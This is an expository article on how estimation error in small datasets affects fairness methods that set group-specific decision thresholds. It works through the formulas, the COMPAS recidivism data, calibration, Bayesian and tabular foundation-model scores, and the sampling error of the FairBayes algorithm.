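# How estimation error in small datasets affects fairness methods that adjust decision thresholds

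## Group-specific thresholds and the probabilities they depend on

Threshold adjustment is a machine learning technique for reducing disparities between groups in the predictions of a classifier, a rule that assigns each person a 1 ("will reoffend", "will repay") or a 0. The analyst estimates the probability that 1 is the right answer for each person. The classifier predicts 1 when that estimate exceeds a cut-off, which the analyst sets separately for each group without retraining the model that produced the estimates. If the analyst knows the true probabilities, no method can be more accurate than this one for several common definitions of fairness. In practice, the analyst has only estimates. These may be close enough with a very large dataset, but researchers test such methods on some datasets of only a few thousand people, and the smaller group may make up a third of them or less.

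### Scores and gaps in a concrete case

Judges across the United States use risk assessments when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores in Broward County, Florida, along with its data, and fairness researchers have used the data ever since.

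Take the prediction of reoffending as the decision. The label Y is 1 for a defendant who reoffends within two years and 0 for one who does not. X stands for the recorded features, such as age and prior offences, and A for the protected group, meaning people who share a value of an attribute such as race or sex, between which the analyst wants to limit disparity. The group-conditional probability

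η_a(x) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x)

is the true probability that a person in group a with features x has label 1. If 38% of all white defendants aged 30 with two prior convictions would reoffend, η_a(x) is 0.38 for each of them. An estimate of it, written η̂_a(x), is the score.

Two measures of disparity recur in this field. Writing Ŷ for the prediction, the demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share predicted 1:

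DDP = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose label is 1, in other words the difference in true positive rates:

DEO = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1).

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. By its counts, COMPAS gave such a score to 2,174 of 3,696 Black defendants (58.8%) and 854 of 2,454 white defendants (34.8%), a demographic parity gap of 0.24. Among defendants who reoffended, the shares were 72.0% and 52.3%, an equal opportunity gap of about 0.20.

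*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity with Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan, where people want the prediction to be 1. In recidivism data, Y = 1 means reoffending, which is the unwelcome prediction, so equal opportunity requires the classifier to flag actual reoffenders at equal rates across groups. It does nothing directly for people who would not reoffend but are flagged anyway. A third measure, the gap in false positive rates, covers them. ProPublica's criticism centred on this gap, with false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

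### The most accurate cut-offs

Suppose for now that the analyst knows η_a(x) exactly and sets no limit on disparity. Predicting 1 for a person is wrong with probability 1 − η_a(x), and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η_a(x). Predicting 1 is less likely to be wrong exactly when η_a(x) is above 1/2, so the most accurate rule uses a threshold of 1/2 in every group.

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that both kinds of mistake weigh the same. If they do not, the threshold changes. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses a threshold of 25% in one example, supposing that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The argument below works the same way for any such threshold.

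A common cut-off at 1/2 produces a demographic parity gap whenever one group has a larger share of its members above it. Let the tolerance δ be the largest gap the user allows. The fair Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate rule that keeps the gap within δ, given the true probabilities. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness*, showed that this rule again compares η_a(x) with a cut-off, now a different one in each group:

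T_a = 1/2 + (2a − 1)t / (2p_a).

Here p_a is the group's share of the population, and the factor 2a − 1 equals +1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. Let group 1 be the group with the larger share of members with probabilities above 1/2. Then t is the smallest non-negative shift that brings the gap within δ. Increasing t raises the cut-off in group 1 and lowers it in group 0, which can only narrow the gap, but it also reduces accuracy because both cut-offs move further from 1/2. If the gap is already within δ at t = 0, both cut-offs stay at 1/2.

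The formula comes from weighing accuracy against disparity one person at a time. Changing someone's prediction from 0 to 1 changes the expected number of correct predictions by η_a(x) − (1 − η_a(x)), or 2η_a(x) − 1. In a population of N people, group a has N·p_a members, so the change also raises the share of that group predicted 1 by 1/(N·p_a). This widens the gap if the person belongs to group 1 and narrows it if the person belongs to group 0. Let t be the weight given to the gap, in units of accuracy. A prediction of 1 is worth making only if 2η_a(x) − 1 exceeds t(2a − 1)/p_a, and solving for η_a(x) gives T_a. The proof in the 2022 paper uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing about maximising one quantity while holding another to a limit.

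Take shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which happen to be those of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data once the analyst leaves out everyone else, and let t = 0.06. Then

T_1 = 0.5 + 0.06/1.2 = 0.55

T_0 = 0.5 − 0.06/0.8 = 0.425.

The prediction changes from 1 to 0 for defendants in the larger group with a probability between 0.5 and 0.55, and from 0 to 1 for defendants in the smaller group with a probability between 0.425 and 0.5. The smaller group's cut-off has moved by 0.075, compared with 0.05 for the larger group.

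This is because each changed prediction has a larger effect on the rate in a small group. Among 1,000 people, narrowing the gap by one percentage point takes six changes in the group of 600 or four in the group of 400. At the cut-offs above, each change loses 0.10 expected correct predictions in the larger group and 0.15 in the smaller group, so narrowing the gap by one point loses 0.6 either way. If these losses differed, the analyst could keep the same gap and make fewer mistakes by making more of the changes in the group with the smaller loss per point. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, which supersedes the 2022 paper, that as the tolerance tightens, each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

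This is a problem for small datasets because the group with the fewest records is also the one whose threshold moves furthest from 1/2, and who gets which prediction depends on the scores near that new threshold.

Equal opportunity leads to a similar rule that also uses p_{Y,a}, the share of group a that has label 1. The cut-off becomes p_a·p_{Y,a} / (2p_a·p_{Y,a} − (2a − 1)t), where t now depends on the equal opportunity gap. If the shares and t are the same as before and half of each group reoffends, the cut-offs are about 0.556 and 0.435. The cut-off now depends on the number of people in the group with label 1, so a group can be "small" because it has few members or because few of them reoffend.

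Neither formula specifies what to predict for people whose probability exactly equals the cut-off. If there are many such people, as can happen when all features are discrete, the optimal rule may have to predict 1 for a random fraction of them.

### Where the idea came from

Hardt and colleagues made threshold adjustment widely known as a step that follows training. They took a score from any existing model and showed how to choose a threshold for each group so that true positive rates match. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, then proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal for demographic parity and for equal false positive rates. Under demographic parity, a rule that must detain the same proportion of each group does best by detaining the riskiest people in each, which means setting a threshold per group. They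 did not give a formula for the thresholds. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, a preprint that appeared the following year as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, rewrote the demographic parity gap as the error rate of guessing a person's group from the prediction. They also found that the optimal classifier thresholds the probability of label 1. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues gave an explicit threshold for exact equal opportunity in 2019. The shift for demographic parity, with its division by twice the group's share, also appears in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021).

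Some contributors to this theory don't recommend using it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a single cut-off holds every defendant to the same standard, which is a form of equality. In their Broward County sample, using a single cut-off to detain 30% of defendants would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. They estimate that removing this difference would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that the cut-offs that produce parity will typically not be the best ones for any of the communities involved. These objections are to the goal of parity and would apply even if the probabilities were perfect.

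### The two things to estimate

An analyst with a finite sample replaces each true quantity in the formula with an estimate, so threshold adjustment is a plug-in method. The FairBayes algorithm in the 2022 paper is one version. The group shares p_a are easy to estimate. In a sample of 6,000 people, for example, a share of one third has a standard error of about 0.006. The scores η̂_a(x) and the thresholds, which depend on the estimated shift t, are harder to estimate accurately.

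An error in a score can put an individual on the wrong side of the cut-off, while an error in t moves the cut-offs for everybody. The estimate of t also depends on the scores, because the analyst finds it by counting how many scores in each group lie above the candidate cut-offs.

Hardt and colleagues left sampling error out of their analysis, reasoning that in the binary case their criteria depend on eight numbers (one for each combination of prediction, group and label), which can be estimated from samples "to very high accuracy" when groups and labels are reasonably balanced. This is reasonable for a fixed yes-or-no prediction and a large dataset, but not for η_a(x), which is a whole function of the features, or for a dataset where one of the eight cells is nearly empty. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) showed that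 estimating the thresholds from a finite sample can reduce accuracy further, beyond the loss that fairness causes even with unlimited data.

### The COMPAS data

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them to court, jail and prison records by name and date of birth. Published sample sizes differ because ProPublica dropped people at several points and used different subsets for different analyses.

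| Sample | Defendants | Black | White | Reoffended within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people with a COMPAS grade | 18,610 | – | – | – |
| Assessed before trial | 11,757 | – | – | – |
| With two years of follow-up | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,251 |
| After the usual filtering | 6,172 | 3,175 | 2,103 | 2,809 |
| Violent reoffending only | 4,020 | 1,918 | 1,459 | 652 |

Most users download the file with 7,214 defendants. The online case study *Predicting Crime* uses this file, which has one row per defendant and 53 columns. The usual filtering removes 1,042 people, mainly those for whom ProPublica could find no charge within 30 days of the COMPAS assessment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked with 3,377 defendants, which is the number of Black and white people in the violent reoffending sample.

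Group sizes depend on how the analyst divides the defendants. Of the 6,172 defendants, 51% are Black, 34% are white, and the remaining 894 are in the sheriff's other categories (Hispanic, Asian, Native American and "Other"). Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng compared 2,103 white defendants with 4,069 non-white defendants. With groups of those sizes, the white group's cut-off under demographic parity moves almost twice as far as the non-white group's. Splitting by sex gives less equal groups, with 1,175 women and 4,997 men, and the women's cut-off would move more than four times as far as the men's.

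The features in the 2022 experiments include prior criminal record, age and whether the charge was a misdemeanour. Researchers typically fit their own scores to such features instead of using the COMPAS grade as η̂. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a documentation sheet for the dataset, lists both the grade and actual reoffending as possible labels, so readers should check which one a model predicts. Researchers usually choose reoffending, which ProPublica defined as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal offences. This label is imperfect because it covers only charges in Broward County. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also reported an important data error in the two-year files.

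The filtered COMPAS sample is small by the standards of the field. The Adult income data, the other common benchmark, has 48,842 records according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, nearly eight times as many. It is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Fewer records are available for any one group and label. The larger COMPAS file contains 966 white defendants who reoffended. If an analyst sets aside 30% of the data for testing, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did with their own sample, about 290 of these defendants are available to measure the white true positive rate, one of the two rates compared in the equal opportunity gap.

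## Estimating the probabilities when a group is small

A shortage of records affects the scores before it affects the thresholds. To estimate η_a(x) for one person, the analyst has to decide whose outcomes to use. People in the same group with almost the same features are the best evidence, but there may be few of them. Including less similar people gives a larger sample, but their probability of reoffending may differ from that person's.

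Statisticians divide the resulting estimation error into variance, the part that would change from one sample to another of the same size, and bias, the part that would remain on average over many such samples. Most ways of estimating scores for a small group reduce one but increase the other.

### How large the errors are

The simplest estimate of a person's probability of having label 1 is the share of similar people in the same group who have that label. With 40 such people and a true probability of 0.5, this share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 0.08. In the earlier example, threshold adjustment moved the larger group's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55. That shift is smaller than the standard error, so the estimate cannot reliably distinguish a person whose true probability is just below 0.50 from one whose true probability is just above 0.55.

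A statistical model does better because each record helps to estimate many people's scores. Logistic regression, the most common choice for a yes-or-no label, treats the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), as a weighted sum of the features. If that form is correct, and the analyst estimates d parameters from n people, the typical error of a score is about

√(η(1 − η)d/n).

The reason is that the variances of the scores, each divided by its own η(1 − η), add up to approximately d across the whole sample. More records spread the same total over more people, while more parameters increase the total. For probabilities near 0.5, the formula gives these typical errors:

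| People used to fit the model | 6 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.061 | 0.112 |
| 1,175 (women in the filtered COMPAS data) | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| 2,103 (white defendants) | 0.027 | 0.049 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.035 |
| 6,172 (all defendants) | 0.016 | 0.028 |

With six parameters and 400 people, a defendant whose true probability is exactly 0.50 would get a score above 0.55 in about one sample in five. With 4,000 people this would happen in about one sample in 200.

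These figures cover only variance, so they understate the error if the model has the wrong form. They also depend heavily on how finely the analyst records the features. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) uses a version of the COMPAS data with 83 different charges. A logistic regression with a separate parameter for each charge would have more than 90 parameters, and its typical error for 2,103 white defendants would be about 0.1.

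### One model for everyone or one per group

A pooled model uses everyone's records and includes group as an input. *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) estimates scores this way and splits the data by group only to set the thresholds. In a logistic regression, the group input adds one parameter, which raises or lowers the log-odds of everyone in the group by the same amount. The model assumes that age, prior convictions and the other features have the same effect on the log-odds in both groups. Separate models drop this assumption, but the analyst must then estimate every parameter from one group's records.

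Suppose there are 4,000 people, 400 of them in the smaller group, and five features with a similar distribution in both groups. A separate model for the smaller group has six parameters and a typical error of 0.061, as in the table. A pooled model needs the 400 records only for the group's overall level, and estimates the five feature effects from all 4,000. The typical error in the smaller group is then

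√(0.25 × (1/400 + 5/4,000)) = 0.031,

about half as large.

Pooling biases the estimates if the groups differ. Suppose one feature has a stronger effect in the smaller group, by Δ in log-odds per standard deviation of the feature. Because nine tenths of the records come from the larger group, the pooled estimate of this effect is too low for the smaller group by about 0.9Δ. Near a probability of 0.5, a small change in log-odds changes the probability by about a quarter as much, so the typical bias in the probability is about 0.22Δ. The pooled model has a lower total squared error when Δ is below about 0.24. With ten times as many people in both groups, that holds only when Δ is below about 0.075. The same difference between groups can therefore justify separate models in a large dataset and pooling in a small one.

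An analyst can also pool most feature effects and let one or two differ by group, if there is good reason to expect a difference. Letting all of them differ in an unpenalised logistic regression gives the same scores as fitting a separate model to each group.

Decision trees and methods built on them can treat groups differently without the analyst specifying how, because the fitting algorithm can split the data by group anywhere in the tree. It does so only where the split improves the overall fit. Analysts usually limit the size of the tree or require a minimum number of people in each branch, and these limits tend to remove splits that affect few people. O'Neill and Costello argue that such regularisation (restricting a model's complexity to reduce variance) mainly affects minorities. They sorted people in the Adult income data into cells whose members share every recorded feature, and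 found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

### Blending the two

A blend takes a weighted average of the two scores, with weight α on the group's own model and 1 − α on the pooled one. If the group's own model has variance v and the pooled model has bias b, and the pooled model's variance is small enough to ignore, the expected squared error is α²v + (1 − α)²b². This is smallest at

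α = b²/(b² + v).

In the example above with Δ = 0.2, b is 0.045. The best weight on the group's own model is about 0.35 with 400 people in the group and 0.84 with 4,000. For the group of 400, the blend has a typical error of about 0.036, lower than both the bias of 0.045 and the separate model's error of 0.061. The analyst does not know b, so they have to choose α by testing several values on data not used for fitting.

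Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, combined a blend with threshold adjustment. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that estimates how common each feature value is among people with each label, then multiplies these frequencies as if the features were independent. Their method fits one such model to everyone and one to each group, and uses the pooled model alone if a group has too few records. They considered five values of α from 0 to 1, and concluded that values between 0.25 and 0.75 gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. They also tested each component alone on the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute:

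| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary naive Bayes | 0.890 | 0.370 | 0.216 |
| Blending only | 0.901 | 0.325 | 0.093 |
| Threshold adjustment only | 0.770 | −0.013 | −0.345 |
| Both | 0.823 | 0.085 | −0.226 |

Adjusting thresholds almost eliminated the demographic parity gap, while blending alone left most of it. Using both was more accurate than adjusting thresholds alone but left a larger parity gap, so the advantage of blending is unclear even on these figures.

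The accuracies are not comparable with other COMPAS results. The test set has only 344 cases, and ordinary classifiers in O'Neill and Costello's experiments reach 67% to 69%. Arthur and colleagues resampled their data with a method that adds artificial records to balance the labels. They appear to have resampled the test data too, since 59% of the people in their Adult test set earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in the original data. Their account of α is also inconsistent, describing higher values as better for accuracy in one passage and better for fairness in another. The experiment shows how to build a blend but gives little guidance on how much weight a small group's own model should get.

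### Calibration within groups

The cut-offs in the fair Bayes-optimal rule are probabilities, so the scores need to be on the same scale in every group. If a group's scores are all 0.05 too low, a cut-off of 0.425 has the effect of a cut-off of 0.475. Scores are calibrated within groups if they match observed frequencies in each group separately. For example, about 60% of white defendants with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and so do about 60% of Black defendants with that score.

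Calibrated scores can still be uninformative. In the larger COMPAS file, 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score of 0.39 for each of them would be perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for deciding which of them should be above the threshold.

A logistic regression that includes group as an input and is fitted without a penalty has one form of calibration: the average score in each group equals that group's observed rate in the training data. This no longer holds if the analyst leaves group out of the inputs or adds a penalty that pulls its coefficient towards zero. The penalty has the most effect when the group is small, because there are few records to counteract it.

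Zeng and colleagues cite a more general result by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), who showed that training without a fairness constraint tends to produce calibration within groups. Their bound on the calibration error depends on the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss minus the expected loss from using the true probabilities.

The simplest case is squared-error loss, where the excess risk is the average of (η̂ − η)² over the population. The calibration error in a group comes from averaging η̂ − η over people in the group with the same score. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in that average, so the typical calibration error cannot exceed the typical error of the scores.

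The guarantee is weaker for a small group because the excess risk is an average over everyone. If group a is a share p_a of the population, its own mean squared error could be as large as the overall figure divided by p_a, which happens when all the error is in that group. The calibration error in the group is therefore at most

√(excess risk/p_a).

For a model with a typical error of 0.03 overall, this limit is 0.032 for a group that makes up 90% of the population and 0.095 for one that makes up 10%, so a model can be close to optimal on average and still be badly calibrated for the smaller group.

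The usual remedy is recalibration, which means fitting a correction that maps the original scores to observed frequencies. More flexible corrections need more data. Suppose 400 people from the small group are available for this step. One correction divides them by score into ten bins of 40 and replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin, which again gives a standard error of 0.08. A correction with two parameters, such as Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the original log-odds, has a typical error of about 0.035. Shifting all the group's log-odds by one constant has an error of about 0.025. Unless the original scores are far off, the ten-bin correction is likely to make them worse.

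Methods that recalibrate many overlapping subgroups have the same problem on a larger scale, since each correction may rest on only a few people. They can also fail where data are plentiful. O'Neill and Costello applied one of them, proportional multicalibration, to data on a bank's marketing calls. In one cell, 5 of 737 customers had accepted the offer, but the recalibrated classifier predicted that all 737 would. O'Neill and Costello suggest that the method overcorrected for low predictions in overlapping subgroups. Their cut-off may also have contributed, because they used the overall positive rate instead of 1/2.

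### Low predicted rates in rare groups

Cunningham and Delany (2021), whose findings O'Neill and Costello summarise, reported that common machine learning models underestimate the positive rate in all groups, and more so in rare ones. The pattern affects many kinds of rare groups, whether or not they are protected.

How to correct a low predicted rate depends on whether it comes from the scores or from the cut-off. If a third of the people in a group have label 1 and the features don't help to distinguish them, the correct score is 0.33 for everyone, and a classifier with a cut-off of 1/2 predicts 1 for nobody. The predicted rate is then far below the true rate despite the correct scores, and a lower cut-off would fix it. If a penalty has pulled the scores themselves too low, they need correcting before the cut-off is adjusted.

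In one of O'Neill and Costello's examples, 34 of 103 non-white married women in the Adult data who worked in offices and shared several other characteristics earned more than $50,000. A decision tree and a neural network both predicted that none of the 103 did. O'Neill and Costello attribute this to regularisation, but scores of 0.33, the group's observed rate, would give the same result with a cut-off of 1/2. Comparing the group's average score with its observed rate, on data not used to fit the models, would distinguish between the two explanations.

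### Bayesian estimates and the Fair Bayesian classifier

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which probabilities are plausible before seeing any outcomes. O'Neill and Costello use a prior that treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If T of the N people in a cell have label 1, the estimated probability is

(T + 1)/(N + 2).

If everyone in a group of 3 reoffended, the estimate is 0.80, and if everyone in a group of 100 did, it is 0.99. The method also produces a posterior distribution, which describes the uncertainty in the estimate. The standard deviation of this distribution is about 0.17 for 3 reoffenders among 6 people (O'Neill and Costello give 0.18) and 0.05 for 51 among 100.

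This prior pulls every estimate towards 0.5, which is a poor default when label 1 is uncommon. In the COMPAS sample for violent reoffending, 16% of defendants have label 1, yet a cell with no reoffenders among two people would get an estimate of 0.25. An analyst can instead pull the estimate towards the group's overall rate r, using (T + mr)/(N + m), where m is the weight of the prior, measured in people. O'Neill and Costello mention a related approach by Foulds and colleagues (2020), which uses information from related groups to improve estimates for small ones. As a cell grows, its own data has more weight in these estimates, as it does in a blend.

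The Fair Bayesian classifier, O'Neill and Costello's method, predicts labels directly from these posteriors. It must give everyone in a cell the same prediction. For each cell, it uses a statistical test to check whether everyone in a new sample of that size could plausibly have label 1, and whether everyone could plausibly have label 0. If only one is plausible, the classifier predicts that label. If both are, which is typical of small cells, an optimisation program chooses a label consistent with the rates in broader subgroups. If neither is plausible, the classifier abstains.

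The COMPAS data contain 5,388 people in 1,485 cells, an average of fewer than four people per cell. The classifier abstained for 516 people (9.6%), all in seven cells. One of these cells contained 126 men who were not white, were aged 25 to 45, faced a misdemeanour battery charge and had similar records. Of these men, 45% had reoffended.

The classifier abstains here because the cell is large enough to show that neither label fits everyone in it. The estimate of 0.45 has a standard error of only about 0.04, and threshold adjustment can use it like any other score. People in a cell of three get a prediction even though their probability is much less certain, so these abstentions do not identify people with unreliable scores.

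On the remaining COMPAS defendants, the classifier was 77.6% accurate, compared with 67.4% for a decision tree, 68.7% for a neural network and 68.5% for the recalibrated logistic regression. O'Neill and Costello measured this on the data they used to build the classifier. They argue that it cannot overfit in the usual sense, because uncertain cells have wide posteriors. But the optimisation program still favours the more common label in each cell, which in a cell with one person is that person's own outcome.

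The pattern across datasets is consistent with this problem. O'Neill and Costello's method beats the best competing method by about nine percentage points on COMPAS, two on the bank data (ten people per cell), and less than one on Adult (33 per cell). They take the large margin on COMPAS as a sign that their method handles small samples better, but fitting to the outcomes in the data would produce the same pattern. They leave a test on held-out data for future work.

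### Foundation models for small tables

Tabular foundation models also use prior information, but they get it from training on other datasets. The best known is TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), which was trained once on millions of artificial datasets. The analyst supplies labelled records as context, and TabPFN returns probabilities for new people without further fitting. These probabilities approximate a Bayesian estimate whose prior reflects the artificial datasets. This is attractive for small samples because the model already contains information about which patterns are common in tables.

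Context size still affects both accuracy and disparity. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, gave TabPFN between 100 and 5,000 labelled records as context. Accuracy increased substantially with more records, especially at the low end, while disparity rose slightly at first and levelled off after about 700 records. They also tried contexts with equal numbers from each group, which reduced disparity only marginally. Balancing requires discarding records from the larger group because current models cannot weight records differently.

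*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) compares TabPFN with standard models on four datasets. With 500 records from Adult, TabPFN had higher accuracy and a smaller demographic parity gap. Across all the tests, however, the paper describes the improvements in fairness as "moderate and inconsistent". Another experiment with 500 Adult records removed 70% of a subgroup of women with long working hours. TabPFN's pre-training did not make up for the missing records, and its gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23, while logistic regression's rose from 0.13 to 0.21.

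*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, covering 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys and 12 from other sources, including COMPAS with race as the protected attribute. On the census tasks, TabPFN version 2.5 had an average accuracy of 77.0% and a demographic parity gap of 0.121, compared with 74.5% and 0.113 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On the other 12 tasks, its lead in accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points. The standard models used default settings, so tuning might narrow the difference. TabPFN did not receive the protected attribute of the people it was scoring, so its scores estimated the probability given the other features alone, rather than the η_a(x) that threshold adjustment calls for.

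In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) used TabPFN to generate an artificial version of the COMPAS data, trained a classifier on it and tested the classifier on real defendants. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, was 0.693, almost the same as the 0.697 from training on real data. The demographic parity gap was 0.338, larger than the averages of 0.218 to 0.254 for the other types of generator they tested. Reproducing the patterns in the data more accurately also preserved more of the disparity, which is some evidence, specific to COMPAS, that better estimates do not remove the need for threshold adjustment.

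None of these four studies applies group-specific thresholds to a foundation model's scores. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji leave corrections after prediction to future work, and the 2026 study with Cresswell compares its own fairness-trained model with constrained training. Golob and colleagues tested corrections after prediction only with data from a different generator. The four studies also report accuracy, ranking and disparity between groups, but not calibration within groups. An analyst using TabPFN scores with group-specific thresholds would have to check that calibration on their own data.

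## Setting the thresholds from a limited sample

After fitting the scores, the analyst still has to estimate the shift t by counting the people above candidate cut-offs. These counts come from a sample, so a shift that makes the gap zero in the data will usually leave some gap among new people.

### The FairBayes algorithm

Zeng and colleagues fit the scores and then search for t. In detail, the steps are:

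1. Fit a model to all the records, with group as an input and no fairness requirement, by minimising an average loss such as squared error.
2. Find the share of each group with a score above 1/2 and take the difference. This is the sample gap at t = 0.
3. If the sample gap is within the tolerance δ, stop and use a cut-off of 1/2 in both groups.
4. Otherwise, search for the value of t at which the sample gap reaches δ, and use the cut-offs for that t.

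For any t, the sample gap is

D̂(t) = (share of group 1 with η̂_1(x) > 1/2 + nt/(2n_1)) − (share of group 0 with η̂_0(x) > 1/2 − nt/(2n_0)),

where n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of people in the two groups and n is the total. The ratio n/n_a replaces 1/p_a in the formula for the true thresholds. Increasing t can only lower D̂(t), so the analyst can search by bisection: take a range that contains the answer, compute the gap at its midpoint, keep the half in which the gap crosses δ, and repeat.

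Suppose there are 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0, and the tolerance is zero. At a cut-off of 1/2, the classifier predicts 1 for 306 people in group 1 (51%) and 152 in group 0 (38%), a gap of 0.13. Setting t = 0.4 would lower group 0's cut-off to 0, so t must lie between 0 and 0.4. The gap is negative at t = 0.2 and t = 0.1 but positive at t = 0.05, so t is between 0.05 and 0.1. Halving the interval a few more times gives t = 0.06, which produces the cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.425 from the earlier example. With these cut-offs, the classifier predicts 1 for 270 people in group 1 and 180 in group 0, or 45% of each group.

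The sample gap changes only when a cut-off passes someone's score, and here it moves in steps of 1/600 or 1/400. The search can therefore miss its target by a fraction of a percentage point, or by more if many people share a score. The search is fast because a new tolerance requires no retraining. Zeng and colleagues produced results for 50 tolerances on the Adult data in 67 seconds.

For equal opportunity, the search uses only people with label 1. The cut-offs follow the equal opportunity formula given earlier, with p_a·p_{Y,a} estimated by the share of the whole sample that belongs to group a and has label 1. The sample gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of label-1 people above the cut-off. If 270 of the 600 people in one group and 160 of the 400 in the other have label 1, the estimates are 0.27 and 0.16, and a shift of 0.06 gives cut-offs of 0.563 and 0.421.

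At this step, the algorithm as printed in the 2022 paper mistakenly subtracts the numbers of label-1 people above the cut-offs without first dividing each by the total number of label-1 people in that group. Two groups with the same true positive rate of 60% would then appear to differ by 66 people (162 minus 96). Anyone who implements the method from the paper should divide before subtracting.

### Sampling error in the gap

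For fixed cut-offs, a positive rate r measured on n_a people has variance r(1 − r)/n_a, and the variances of two separate groups add up. With 600 and 400 people and positive rates of 0.45, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.45 × 0.55/600 + 0.45 × 0.55/400) = 0.032.

FairBayes chooses t to make the sample gap zero, so any sampling error at that t becomes a real gap in the population. For about one sample in three, the population gap is larger than 0.032 in either direction, and for one in 20 it is larger than 0.063.

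The error is larger for equal opportunity because only people with label 1 count. With 270 and 160 of them and true positive rates near 0.6, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4/270 + 0.6 × 0.4/160) = 0.049,

and one sample in 20 leaves a gap larger than 0.096.

Most of this error comes from the smaller group. Adding 400 people to the larger group would reduce the standard error for demographic parity from 0.032 to 0.029, while adding them to the smaller group would reduce it to 0.027.

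Error in the estimated gap also makes the cut-offs uncertain. In the example, increasing t from 0 to 0.06 closed a gap of 0.13, so each 0.01 increase in t reduced the gap by about 0.022 on average. An error of 0.032 in the gap therefore means an error of about 0.015 in t, which moves the larger group's cut-off by 0.012 and the smaller group's by 0.018. If fewer people had scores near the cut-offs, t would be harder to estimate, but a given error in t would change fewer predictions.

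Setting a tolerance δ above zero does not protect against estimation error. When the initial gap exceeds δ, FairBayes reduces it only until the sample gap equals δ, because reducing it further would lower accuracy. The population gap is then about as likely to be above δ as below it. To keep the population gap from exceeding 0.10 in more than one sample in 20, an analyst would need to aim for a sample gap of about 0.047, which is 0.10 minus 1.645 standard errors. With a tolerance of 0.05, even aiming for a sample gap of zero would miss that one-in-20 target, because the population gap would exceed 0.05 in about one sample in eight.

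The published FairBayes results on real data do not show how the gap would vary between samples of people. On Adult with a tolerance of zero, Zeng and colleagues report an average gap of 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.003 over 20 runs, but the runs differed only in how the training algorithm ordered the records into batches.

### Training data or held-out data

The calculation above also assumes that the scores behave the same way on new people as on the people in the sample. FairBayes fits the scores and sets the thresholds on the same records, and an overfitted model gives its training records scores that are too close to their labels.

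In an unpenalised logistic regression with d parameters and n people, changing one person's label from 0 to 1 raises that person's score by about d/n on average. A person in the training data with label 1 and a true probability of 0.5 therefore scores about 0.5d/n higher than a new person with the same features. If an analyst fits separate 20-parameter models to groups of 400 and 3,600 people, this excess is 0.025 in the smaller group and 0.003 in the larger. If each 0.01-wide band of scores near the cut-off contains 1.5% of a group's label-1 members, the training data overstate the true positive rate by nearly 4 percentage points in the smaller group and by less than half a point in the larger. Thresholds that equalise the true positive rates on the training data would then give the smaller group a rate about 3 points lower than the larger group's on new people.

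Demographic parity is less sensitive to this problem when the model is a regression with few parameters, because the search ignores labels and new people's scores are spread much like the training scores. More flexible models can make the training scores useless for either measure. A decision tree grown until every leaf is pure gives each training record a score of 0 or 1. Moving a cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 then changes no training predictions, so the search has no basis for choosing a value in that range.

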